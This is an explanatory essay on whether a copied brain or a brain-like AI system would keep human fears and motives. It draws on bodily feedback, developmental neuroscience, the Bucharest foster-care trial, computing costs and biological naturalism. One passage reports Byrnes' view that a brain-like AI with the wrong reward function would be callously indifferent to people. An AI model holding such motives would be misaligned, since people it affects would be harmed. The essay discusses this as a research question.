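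Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease that damages the nerves controlling the heart and blood vessels, so the heart barely speeds up under stress. In 2004, Heims, Critchley and colleagues reported that a small group of patients did broadly as well as healthy people on tests of social and motivational functioning. But the disease usually starts in middle age or later. By then, the brain has had decades to learn which situations are frightening and may be able to recognise them without the body's signals.

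People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can move little more than their eyes, usually because of a stroke in the brainstem. Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association in 2011. Of the 65 people who gave usable answers, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Many members did not reply, and those who did may have been happier than the rest. The survey also provides little evidence about fear. Most patients can still feel their bodies, and their hearts can still race, so the syndrome impairs movement much more than feedback from the organs.

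This is good evidence that an adult can lose a lot of bodily feedback and keep a rich emotional life. It is compatible with the mouse experiment, where the heart increased caution but the brain could also produce caution without the heart's contribution. But no patient has lost all bodily feedback, as a brain emulation with no simulated body would. The patients also grew up with normal feedback, so they tell us little about a brain-like system that never had any.

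### Learning and steering

S.M. could recognise a snake but did not want to avoid it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, builds a general theory of motivation on a similar separation in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He thinks the cortex begins life with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world from experience. A second system, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains reactions that evolution built in. It provides a reward signal that makes pain bad and makes food good when the person is hungry. The learning part works out how to get more reward.

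A child's fear of dogs might develop like this. The steering part reacts to the pain of a bite without any training. Once the learning part has linked dogs with bites, the sight of a dog is enough to set off the reaction. Byrnes thinks even the desire for friendship or justice comes, directly or indirectly, from the steering part.

One of his arguments uses MuZero, a program that learned to play games such as chess and Go by trial and error. If programmers set its reward to zero whatever it did, he says, it would produce random outputs forever. A simplified learning rule shows why:

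V(new) = V + α(r − V)

V is the program's estimate of an action's value, r is the reward it receives, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. If every V starts at zero and r is always zero, no V ever changes, so the program has no basis for choosing one action over another.

Byrnes also cites rodent research that found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus controlling aggression, parenting and other social behaviour. A third argument relies on Hume's law, the principle that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. This argument is less convincing because Hume's law is about what people can justify, while Byrnes is asking what causes them to want things.

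His claim that the cortex learns from scratch is controversial. As he acknowledges, evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would probably reject it, because they think evolution gave the mind specialised abilities. If they are right, a copy of the cortex might include some innate tendencies. The MuZero example shows only that this kind of learner needs a reward from somewhere, not that the hypothalamus and brainstem provide all of it in people.

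If Byrnes is roughly right, an emulation of only an adult's cortex would leave out the source of the person's motives. The copy might seem normal at first, because its cortex would already have learned what the person valued. But if it kept learning without reward, at a learning rate of α = 0.1, an action's value would fall from 10 to 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 after 20 attempts. Some fears might last longer than likes, since a copy that avoided dogs would never discover that they no longer hurt. Switching off learning would preserve the old values but prevent the copy from forming new memories.

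The builders of a brain-like system grown from scratch would have to write its reward function themselves. If they left out pain or the drives behind human friendship, the system could learn as much about the world as a person and plan as well, yet want something quite different. Byrnes expects that the wrong reward function would make it callously indifferent to people, but nobody has built such a system. The more modest claim that a capable learner can have very different motives from a person follows fairly directly from how reinforcement learning works.

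Byrnes doesn't think such a system would need a whole physical body. He cites the acclaimed author and poet Christopher Nolan, who was quadriplegic all his life. If hormones turn out to be necessary for intelligence, Byrnes says, programmers can add virtual ones. This is a reasonable answer about intelligence, but copying a particular person's motives is more demanding because, as with leptin, the virtual hormones would have to suit that person's sensitivity to them.

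## How early experience shapes fear and motivation

If most of the knowledge in the cortex is learned, as Byrnes thinks, a person's fears depend on what has happened to them, and perhaps on how old they were at the time. A copy of an adult brain could retain the effects of that experience. The builders of a new brain-like system would have to supply the experience or find a substitute, so they would need to know how much of a brain can develop from genes without experience.

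### What a genome can specify

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares the information in a genome with the information in a brain's wiring diagram. Picking out one target among N neurons takes log₂N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Listing the targets of S synapses therefore takes S × log₂N bits. DNA has four letters, so each letter stores two bits.

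| | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | about 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | about 7,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to pick out one target | 8.2 | 37 |
| Bits to list every connection | about 58,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits in the genome | about 2 × 10⁸ | about 6 × 10⁹ |

The worm's genome could hold more than 3,000 copies of the list of its neural connections, but the human list is about 600,000 times too long for the human genome, even if it leaves out the strength of each synapse.

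A genome can hold wiring rules instead of a list of connections, so experience need not supply everything the genome doesn't list. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. Some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows and others dig simple ones, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Evolution favours innate behaviour because an animal that can feed and flee at birth has an advantage over one that needs a month to learn.

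Learning is more useful when surroundings change too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador describes innate circuits as a scaffold that experience fills in. For fear, the scaffold would include the circuits for freezing and fleeing, a few built-in triggers, and the ability to learn others.

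### Kittens and critical periods

Sometimes the brain's basic wiring itself needs experience at the right age. In experiments reported in 1963, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut before it began to see and reopened it two or three months later. They then showed patterns to each eye and recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. In a normal cat, each eye can influence about 85% of these cells. After three months of closure, the closed eye could influence about 7%, although the eye itself still worked.

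Hubel and Wiesel later found that kittens are vulnerable to having an eye closed from about the fourth week of life until the end of the third month. At the peak of this vulnerability, closing an eye for six days did about as much damage as closing it for the whole first three months. Closing an adult cat's eye had no detectable effect. Kittens deprived throughout the first three months recovered very little. This stage is therefore a critical period, when certain experience has lasting effects that later experience cannot fully replace.

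The end of the critical period depends partly on chemistry. In 2002, Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to break down the nets of molecules that surround some neurons in the visual cortex of adult rats. Closing one eye could then shift the cells' responses again. A map of synapses does not include these nets. If a copy of an adult brain lacked them, or some equivalent limit on learning, its synapses might be too easy to change, and it could lose old fears or pick up new ones faster than the original.

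Also in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein described an experiment with other kittens, which lived in the dark except for three hours a day in pairs inside a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. A bar connected the harness to a small gondola that carried the other kitten, so both saw much the same movement, but only the walking kitten produced it. After about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither reliably, although they had spent as long in the light.

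The carried kittens caught up after two days of moving freely in the light, so they needed the experience they had missed, but had not passed a critical period for it. They may also have learned less while being carried because they paid less attention, since nothing they saw depended on what they did.

### Crawling and the fear of heights

Human infants also learn to avoid drops after they begin to move around on their own. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments with a "visual cliff", a large table with a clear, solid top. Tiles lie just beneath the surface on one side and four feet below it on the other, so the infant seems to be looking over an edge.

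Infants who have just started crawling will usually cross the deep side of a visual cliff when their mothers call them, but they refuse once they have more crawling experience. When an experimenter lowers an infant towards the deep side, the heart slows in younger infants and speeds up in older ones. Mothers report that infants who would have plunged off a bed start avoiding edges within two to four weeks of learning to crawl.

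Campos and his colleague Bertenthal proposed that the change in the infants comes from balance. A crawling infant learns to sense its own movement from the way the scenery streams past at the edges of its vision. At a drop the nearest surfaces are far away, so the streaming nearly stops and the infant feels unsteady. The infants can see depth two or three months before the change, so the start of depth perception does not explain it. Painful falls do not seem to explain it either, because they have little or no relation to which infants avoid the edge.

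To test this, Dahl and colleagues randomly chose some infants who couldn't yet crawl and let them drive a small motorised cart with a joystick. Afterwards, these infants swayed more than the others when the side walls of a room moved, and their heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides of the cliff. In a statistical analysis, the extra sensitivity to the moving walls accounted for the difference on the cliff. Because the driving was randomly assigned, this is good evidence that moving oneself can cause the wariness. The evidence that it does so by increasing sensitivity to the moving walls is weaker, because that sensitivity was not randomly assigned. Wariness usually develops through crawling, but a few infants become wary before they can move around at all.

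The psychologist Karen Adolph and her colleagues doubt that these infants are afraid. Infants who learned to avoid drops while crawling often step over the edge when they first walk, which suggests that they learned what they could manage while crawling rather than that heights are dangerous. If Adolph is right, a copied person in an unfamiliar body might misjudge a drop at first, even if the scan was accurate.

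Some of the other skills that come with crawling seem to have no strict deadline. Infants in Beijing who started crawling two to four months later than the American norm were poor at finding hidden objects, but they then improved with crawling experience, whatever age they started.

### Learning to fear snakes

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while monkeys raised in laboratories usually are not. In 1984, Susan Mineka and colleagues let six young laboratory-reared monkeys watch their wild-reared parents react to snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid, although no snake had ever hurt them, and they were still afraid three months later.

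Monkeys learn some fears more readily than others by watching another monkey. Michael Cook and Mineka edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version learned to fear snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not learn to fear flowers. Monkeys learned equally well to use either picture as a cue for food, so the flowers were not simply harder to notice or remember.

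The monkeys therefore seem to inherit a readiness to learn to fear snakes, and they may never develop the fear without an experience that triggers it. The order of experiences also matters, since most monkeys that Mineka and Cook first showed a companion behaving calmly around snakes did not become afraid after later watching a frightened companion. These experiments used small groups, but the contrast between snakes and flowers is hard to explain by general learning ability alone. A brain-like system without this inherited readiness might learn to fear flowers as easily as snakes.

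### Growing up in an institution

The best experimental evidence on human upbringing comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001 with 136 abandoned children aged 6 to 31 months. They lived in six Romanian institutions with too few staff to give them much individual attention. The researchers drew names from a hat and offered half the children foster care. The other half continued with whatever care the authorities provided, although all but 13 had also moved to families by age 18.

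In *Causal effects of the early caregiving environment on development of stress response*, McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2015) tested 91 of these children at an average age of nearly 13, along with 47 Romanian children who had never lived in an institution. The children prepared and gave a speech, did mental arithmetic in front of judges, received feedback from peers, and attempted a frustrating task.

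The neglected children had weaker stress responses, unlike rats, whose responses become stronger after long separations from their mothers. During the speech, heart rate and blood pressure rose less in the children assigned to ordinary care than in those assigned to foster care, and their cortisol response over the session was also smaller. The foster children's responses were closer to those of children from ordinary families, but still somewhat weaker. Foster care had no detectable effect on responses to the frustrating task. Several of the differences only just passed the usual statistical threshold, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one measurement.

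Despite their weak bodily response to stress, the children assigned to ordinary care had more internalising problems, a category that covers anxiety and depression, according to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023), which combines nearly 20 years of results. They also had more trouble forming attachments to their caregivers, one of the largest effects in the trial. Another paper from the project, *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, links early deprivation to difficulty learning associations, including which things bring reward or harm. Neglect may therefore affect how readily children acquire wants and fears as well as how strongly they react.

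The age at which children entered foster care seemed to matter. Those placed before 24 months had a larger cortisol response than those placed later. For the nerves that slow the heart, the cutoff was 18 months. McLaughlin and colleagues take this as evidence of a sensitive period, a looser term than critical period. But the lottery decided only who received foster care, not at what age. Because the children had entered institutions at or soon after birth, those placed later had also been deprived for longer, so it is hard to tell whether age itself mattered or just the amount of neglect. In the 2023 analysis, which did not include stress responses, the advantage of earlier placement for IQ and other outcomes had faded by adolescence. All the foster children had joined their families by 33 months, so the trial did not test the effect of moving at a later age, such as five or ten.

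The direction of the effect also varies between studies. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* describes rhesus monkeys that had high cortisol after their mothers abused them in the first three months. Researchers could swap infants between mothers to separate the effect of abuse from that of genes. *Early childhood stress responses to psychosocial stressors* finds both raised and lowered cortisol among children from institutions. A modeller who knew only that someone had a hard childhood could not tell whether to raise or lower the stress response.

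### What a scan inherits

A copied adult does not need to go through childhood again. In Sandberg and Bostrom's equation, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), the next state depends only on the current input, I, and the current state, x(t). The past can therefore affect what someone does next only through the traces it has left in their current state. Replaying childhood to a copy that already had those traces would add a second set of effects.

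This works only if the scan records the traces of early experience, which are not all in the same place. A monkey that has learned to fear snakes probably has stronger synapses in the circuits for threat. Parts of a person's stress response may be stored elsewhere. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that prolonged early stress could reduce the number of receptors in the pituitary, a gland just below the brain, for the hormone that starts the release of cortisol. It could also make the hippocampus more sensitive to cortisol, so that the brain shuts off the response sooner. A map of synapses would miss both changes, and a scan of the brain alone might leave out the pituitary. If the modellers filled the gap with average values, the copy might remember a neglected childhood but react to stress like someone who was not neglected.

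Such a mistake could go unnoticed for years. In *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, stressful events at age 12 predicted behaviour problems at 16 only among the Bucharest children who had not been assigned to foster care. Similarly, a copy of a brain that lacked some trace of its past might pass every test in calm conditions but respond differently from the original after a stressful year.

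### The objection from a single snapshot

In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess argues that no scan of a single moment can capture a person. He compares relying on such a scan to recording a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and claiming to have the whole piece. He thinks researchers would have to record the brain for many years as it developed and interacted with its body, its surroundings and other people.

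This is a good objection to the kind of scan he describes, which records only activity. Nobody could work out the next note from a millisecond of sound, but a scan of the brain's structure is more like having the score and knowing which bar the orchestra has reached. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool patients so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops, and most of these patients wake with their memories and personality intact. Whatever makes a person's character last must therefore survive in the brain's structure and chemistry when this activity stops.

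The objection is stronger for slow processes. Suppose two synapses both have a strength of 10 on the day of the scan. The first is stable. The second grew stronger the day before and is fading towards its old strength of 4, according to

w(t) = 4 + 6e^(−t/30)

where t is the time in days. After 30 days its strength is about 6.2, and after 90 days it is about 4.3. A scan that measured only strength would treat the two synapses as identical, and the copy might keep for life a fear that the original lost within months.

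A second scan a month later would reveal the difference, but mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroys it. The single scan would therefore have to show the molecules that make a synapse stable, and scientists would have to learn from other brains what those molecules do. Recordings made while the person was alive could help with other slow changes. For example, a few months of blood tests and sleep records would cover a monthly hormone cycle. This would require more than a single scan but much less than the lifelong recording Bess asks for.

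He also insists that the copy would need a human-like body and a human social setting, with friends, enemies, work and loneliness. He is partly right, because some of what keeps people as they are lies outside their heads. For example, a woman who is afraid of dogs may cope because her husband always walks on the side nearest the dog. Even a lifelong recording of her brain would not give the copy that help.

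Another reason Bess wants the whole history is that he thinks a person's identity unfolds over a lifetime. On that view, a copy might want and fear everything the original did and still not be the same person. That would be a claim about identity, and would give us no reason to expect the copy to behave differently.

### Raising a system from scratch

A system with no earlier life inherits no traces of early experience. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes imagines programmers writing code that plays roughly the part of a genome, including the system's learning rules, and then letting the system learn from experience. He expects them to leave out any part of the brain that intelligence doesn't require. They might leave out something that matters only to motivation, because the system would still pass tests of ability without it. Byrnes thinks such systems will have "radically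 nonhuman motivations" by default.

The experience doesn't have to take its natural form. Infants who drove a cart became wary of drops without crawling, and monkeys learned to fear snakes from a videotape. These substitutes preserved what the learners needed, since the cart let the infants control their own movement and the videotape showed the monkeys a frightened monkey. But substitutes can fail for subtle reasons. Infants who dragged themselves along on their bellies were no better at finding hidden objects than infants who couldn't crawl, possibly because the effort left them too little attention for their surroundings.

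Care would be much harder to replace. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that the quality of care helped to explain why the Bucharest foster children managed daily life better in adolescence. This suggests that the system's builders might have to provide someone who responds to it, as well as interesting surroundings. Relying on a human carer would also limit how fast they could raise it. Running the system at 100 times normal speed would fit 18 years of childhood into about 66 days, but a carer's one-second reply would seem to the system to take 100 seconds. The builders could use artificial carers, although nobody has shown that those would produce human-like motives.

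Builders might not entirely avoid the problem of timing by leaving out critical periods. In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto showed blurred pictures to an artificial neural network at the start of its training. If the blur lasted too long, the network never reached normal accuracy on sharp pictures, although nobody had programmed it with a critical period. But the builders could start again after a failed attempt, and they would have to succeed only once, because every copy of the finished system would retain the effects of its early experience, just as the copy of an adult does.

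### Why a faithful copy would still change

Even a perfect copy would become less like the original over time if the two lived in different places. They would have the same rule f and starting state x but different inputs I, so their states would diverge. As Zador notes, certain cells in the hippocampus form a new map whenever an animal enters an unfamiliar environment, so a copy would begin to change as soon as it explored a virtual house.

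Fears would change more slowly. Suppose fear follows the learning rule from the MuZero example, again with α = 0.1. A fear of dogs that starts at 10 will stay at 10 if the original keeps meeting dogs that rate a 10, but will fall to 10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 if the copy meets ten harmless dogs, each rated 0. Real fear is more complicated, because people and animals often keep the old memory while also learning that a particular place is safe. A copy that had become calm around dogs in a virtual park might be frightened again by one in a real street.

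Surroundings continue to matter after early childhood. In the Bucharest trial, 37 of 65 foster children had left their original foster family by the last assessment, at ages 16 to 18. Those who had stayed had better cognitive and physical outcomes and fewer psychological problems. Staying was not randomly assigned, and some children may have moved because they already had difficulties, but the two groups had been similar as infants. McEwen (2012) describes how social and physical surroundings affect both brain and body through hormones, nerves and the immune system. If the copy's virtual body lacked these connections, the same surroundings would affect the copy differently.

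Anyone testing a copy therefore needs to compare it with the original soon after the scan, or give both the same experiences. A difference that appeared after five years apart would not prove that the scan had failed. Freezing the copy's synapses would not keep it faithful either, because the original would also have become less afraid after five years among gentle dogs.

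## Whether biological hardware can be replaced

For most of the influences described so far, such as hormones and heartbeats, the obvious remedy is to simulate them too. This assumes a computer can do what living cells do. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this would take too much computing power. Others think a computer could match everything a brain does and still feel nothing, in which case more computing power would not help.

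### What it costs to compute a brain

The computation required depends largely on how much of each cell the model includes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron, which tracks only a voltage, takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. A neuron with realistic ion channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, to represent its branches. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, although some models use thousands.

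The least demanding model needs 86 billion neurons × 4 operations × 1,000 milliseconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for each second of brain activity. The table extends this calculation, with a range of 300 to 1,000 operations for ion channels and the assumption that five compartments need five times as many operations as one.

| Model of each neuron | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for the whole brain |
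|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ion channels, one compartment | 300–1,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 8.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ion channels, five compartments | 1,500–5,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ to 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If it ran at full efficiency, it could update the neurons in any of these models in real time.

Simulating synapses takes more computation. The brain has around 10¹⁴ of them, and a simulation typically updates each one 10,000 times a second. One operation per update requires 10¹⁸ operations a second, and ten require 10¹⁹, which is more than El Capitan can perform. The Colossus cluster built by the AI company xAI could in theory exceed 10²⁰ at lower precision, and it had only 100,000 chips when Zanichelli and colleagues described it.

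Programmers can reduce the computation by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If the average neuron fired once a second, the synapses would need 10¹⁴ updates a second instead of 10¹⁸. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the program has to keep track of the spikes, and neurons modeled with ion channels still need continuous updates.

Memory may run out before processing power does. Storing one 32-bit number for each synapse takes 400 terabytes, so El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory could hold about 13 numbers per synapse and nothing else. That might be too few if the chemistry of each synapse matters. Memory has also grown much more slowly than processing power. El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

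These totals leave out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses. A model that followed every atom would include them all. But molecular dynamics simulations, which calculate how atoms move, usually span picoseconds or nanoseconds, and a few microseconds on powerful machines. An ion channel may take milliseconds or even seconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

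Modellers can often do without the atoms, however. A typical ion-channel model replaces them with the fraction n of channels (or of their gates) that are open:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here α is the rate at which closed channels open, and β is the rate at which open ones close. If α is 3 per millisecond and β is 1, n settles at 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Molecular dynamics can help researchers work out such rates in advance, and the brain simulation can then leave out the atoms. It is less clear whether similar shortcuts exist for everything else in a cell that affects what a person does.

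### The argument from efficiency

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), doubts that they do. She asks what people could feasibly build, rather than what is possible in principle. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.

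A laptop's hardware can be replaced because its designers made sure that only the pattern of 0s and 1s matters. Chirimuuta thinks this isn't true of the brain. Artificial neural networks run on silicon but leave out the chemistry that affects how animals learn. Simulating every molecular signal might account for that learning, but would take too much computing power.

She doubts on evolutionary grounds that anything in between would work. She imagines using a person's arm to send signals. If only two positions count, each signal carries one bit. If the receiver can distinguish 32 angles, each signal carries five bits (2⁵ = 32), but this code depends on how arms move and would be hard to transfer to an on–off switch. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have favoured signals that exploit many physical properties of living cells, including chemical reactions that use less energy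 than spikes. A model that leaves out those properties would then fail to reproduce some of what the brain does.

This is a good reason to expect chemistry to matter, but a weak reason to expect most of its details to. The stomach circuits of crabs evolved under the same pressure to save energy, yet circuits with similar rhythms have parameters that differ several-fold between animals. Chirimuuta herself wrote in an earlier review, quoted in Cao (2022), *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, that living systems keep their functions steady despite constant disturbances. The important patterns may therefore be hard to see in single cells or even small circuits. If so, a useful model might be able to leave out a great deal of detail.

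Chirimuuta also cites Arkhipov and colleagues (2018), whose extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. She does not estimate the resources needed to simulate the brain's chemical signals, but suggests this for further work. Without an estimate, it is hard to know whether the obstacle is today's budgets or a limit that no future computer could overcome.

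The efficiency argument is about what a brain can do, so it applies to behaviour and the motives behind it. Chirimuuta thinks digital computers cannot feasibly achieve certain human capacities, including consciousness. But if someone built a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain, its inefficiency would be no reason to think it felt nothing.

### Energy and brain-like chips

In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard made a similar argument based on energy. As Chirimuuta explains it, even if thinking is a kind of computation, it might need too much energy to be feasible in anything except neurons. She cites figures of about 17 watts for a human brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, nearly 120,000 times as much.

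If a brain emulation needed about as much power as this cluster, 2 megawatts, the electricity for one copy would cost about $1.75 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a large company could afford. A million copies would use 2 terawatts, more than half of the electricity the world generates, so energy would limit how many copies people could run. A model that included much more chemistry might need far more power, but nobody knows how much.

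Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some features of nervous systems, could reduce the energy needed. Some of these chips save work by computing only when a spike arrives. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Intel's Hala Point system has over 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 times as many neurons and 800 times as many synapses.

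But most neuromorphic designs leave out chemical signals, just as ordinary artificial neural networks do. They could simulate spikes more efficiently but would not restore the effect of a missing hormone. Some researchers are experimenting with artificial membranes that contain structures like ion channels. Chirimuuta expects that matching the whole brain would require living tissue.

### Mortal computation

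Efficient hardware may also be harder to copy. In 2022, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described "mortal computation", in which what a system has learned is useful only on the hardware that learned it. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can run on another machine and give the same result. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth explains that getting the same result requires continual error correction, which uses energy. He concludes that the brain is too efficient to work this way.

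Seth cites early work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. A circuit diagram would not have shown either dependence.

But measuring the hardware can make it possible to transfer what it has learned. Suppose a chip multiplies its input by a learned setting w and by a gain g, which varies slightly between chips. The first chip has g = 1.2 and learns w = 5, so an input of 1 gives an output of 6. On a second chip with g = 0.9, the same setting gives 4.5. Someone who knows both gains can change w to 6/0.9 ≈ 6.7 and get 6 again. A digital simulation could simply store the original w and g.

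If brains are mortal in this sense, a scan has to capture the properties of individual neurons as well as their synapses, which makes copying harder but not impossible. Neuromorphic chips that use analogue signals have the same problem, because each chip differs slightly from the next. A digital computer might therefore suit a copied brain better, although it uses more energy.

Another proposal would avoid measuring the hardware. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) conjectures that a model trained only to predict brain activity and behaviour could become indistinguishable from the original animal, even in its conscious states. He estimates that recording 128 parts of the brain in each of 15 rodents for two years would produce about as much data as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

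Mitelut's evidence includes operations in which surgeons electrically stimulated patients' brains and caused emotions, or even a desire to act. This shows that such experiences can occur without their usual triggers, but not that they can occur without brain tissue, since the tissue still has to respond to the current. Despite its name, Mitelut's "emulator" would be only a simulation, and it might fail in response to a danger that the recorded animals never faced.

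### When fuel is also a signal

Rosa Cao is a functionalist, but she thinks the brain's functions are so intricate that very few other materials could perform them. This is partly because the brain handles energy and information in closely connected ways.

Cells use the molecule ATP for energy, but neurons and some glia also use it as a signal. As cells break down ATP, they produce adenosine, which makes people sleepy. Caffeine works mainly by blocking adenosine's receptors. A simulated neuron doesn't need ATP for energy, so a programmer might leave it out. But without some replacement for adenosine, the simulated brain might not get tired in the normal way, and tiredness affects what people are willing to do.

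Some spikes also protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, according to research by Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) that Seth cites. Other neurons receive these spikes too, so leaving them out of a simulation could change the network's activity. A programmer could add a variable for the level of the compounds and make the model neuron fire when it rose, even though the compounds could not damage the model neuron.

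Glia matter as well. Cao cites research in which astrocytes, a type of glia, directly controlled startle responses in fruit flies. The simulated flies built from the connectome contain only neurons, so they lack cells that help produce a reaction to danger.

Nitric oxide is harder to include. Brain cells use this gas as a signal, and it passes freely through cell membranes, so it can affect neurons that have no synapse with its source. According to Seth, Cao argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. An artificial neuron working among living ones would need chemical sensors all over its surface, which is a serious problem.

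The amount of computation needed to simulate the gas depends on the resolution. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10¹² cubes that are 10 micrometres wide. If a program updates the amount of gas in each cube 1,000 times a second, with 10 operations per update, it performs 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, fewer than simulating the ion channels requires. But if differences over a single micrometre matter, the program needs 1,000 times as many cubes and probably more frequent updates. The simulation may therefore be feasible or far out of reach, depending on how precisely the brain responds to the gas.

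Cao says she is concerned with how the brain functions, not whether a copy would be conscious. Her argument applies to both behaviour and motivation, because chemicals such as adenosine affect both. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions. Recognising a picture of a snake might be one such ability. Reacting to a real snake as a particular person would, whether rested, hungry or ill, would depend on many more of the processes she describes.

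The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also argued that metabolism, the chemistry by which cells get and use energy, is hard to separate from thought. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith expects that replacing living neurons with silicon parts would change how the brain works and how the person behaves. The causes would include metabolism, electric fields and the precise timing of signals. Even if he is right, simulating the missing processes might restore the behaviour, but that would not settle whether the copy felt anything.

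### Biological naturalism

Seth defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living things can be conscious, though some living things may not be. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines as what a system can do. A sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may therefore be intelligent itself, just as a computer really can play a form of chess. His main claim is about experience, so a copy could behave like the original without refuting it.

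Seth's argument starts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't match. He thinks the brain also makes predictions about the body, mainly to control it. A predicted temperature of 37 °C, for example, can act as a set point, and the person sweats or shivers until the body matches it. Seth links this control to emotion, which would help explain why emotions feel good or bad.

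He points out that individual brain cells also regulate themselves and continually rebuild their own parts. He can't find a clear boundary between the processes that keep the brain alive and those that produce the mind, so he suspects that consciousness depends on life.

Emotion is plausibly linked to control of the body, but the further inference that consciousness requires life is much weaker. Liver cells also rebuild themselves, apparently without feeling anything, so consciousness must depend partly on how the brain is organised. Seth would need another reason to think that the same organisation could not produce consciousness in a non-living system.

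Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but rejects his reliance on prediction. His example is a male funnel-web spider, which can live in its den for decades and ambush passing prey. To mate, the spider must leave the den for much less predictable surroundings. A spider that always avoided surprises would stay in its den and have no offspring. Seth has replied to similar objections by saying that living things must let some things change in order to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction is not a way of keeping things the same.

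The dispute is mainly about consciousness, but the spider example also suggests that a copy driven only to keep its body stable would never take the risks people take for love or curiosity.

Other commentators question whether Seth has found any property that only living things have. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might also occur in non-living systems. The commentary *Diverse Intelligence* considers it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness.

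Seth accepts that life need not be based on carbon, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He thinks a digital simulation of metabolism would probably not be enough for consciousness, because it would not keep anything alive. Neuromorphic hardware might come closer, but in his view a machine that had to rebuild its own parts to survive would be a stronger candidate.

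*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, raises a difficulty for one form of biological naturalism. Suppose two systems learn, plan and cooperate equally well, but only one is conscious. Consciousness then seems to play no important role in these abilities. The same reasoning applies to fear. If a copy that felt nothing could be as cautious as the original, its lack of feeling would be no reason to expect recklessness. Testers should be able to find a difference in its behaviour if the lack of feeling did make it less cautious.

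### Biological computationalism

In Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose "biological computationalism", a compromise between biological naturalism and the view that the right program is enough for consciousness. They accept that brains compute, but think the computations that support consciousness depend on the physical and energetic properties of the system performing them.

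Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* describes two features of the brain that Malinkovic and Aru consider important. First, processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, are inseparable, which helps the brain save energy. Second, the brain combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuously varying quantities, because its cells work in fluid.

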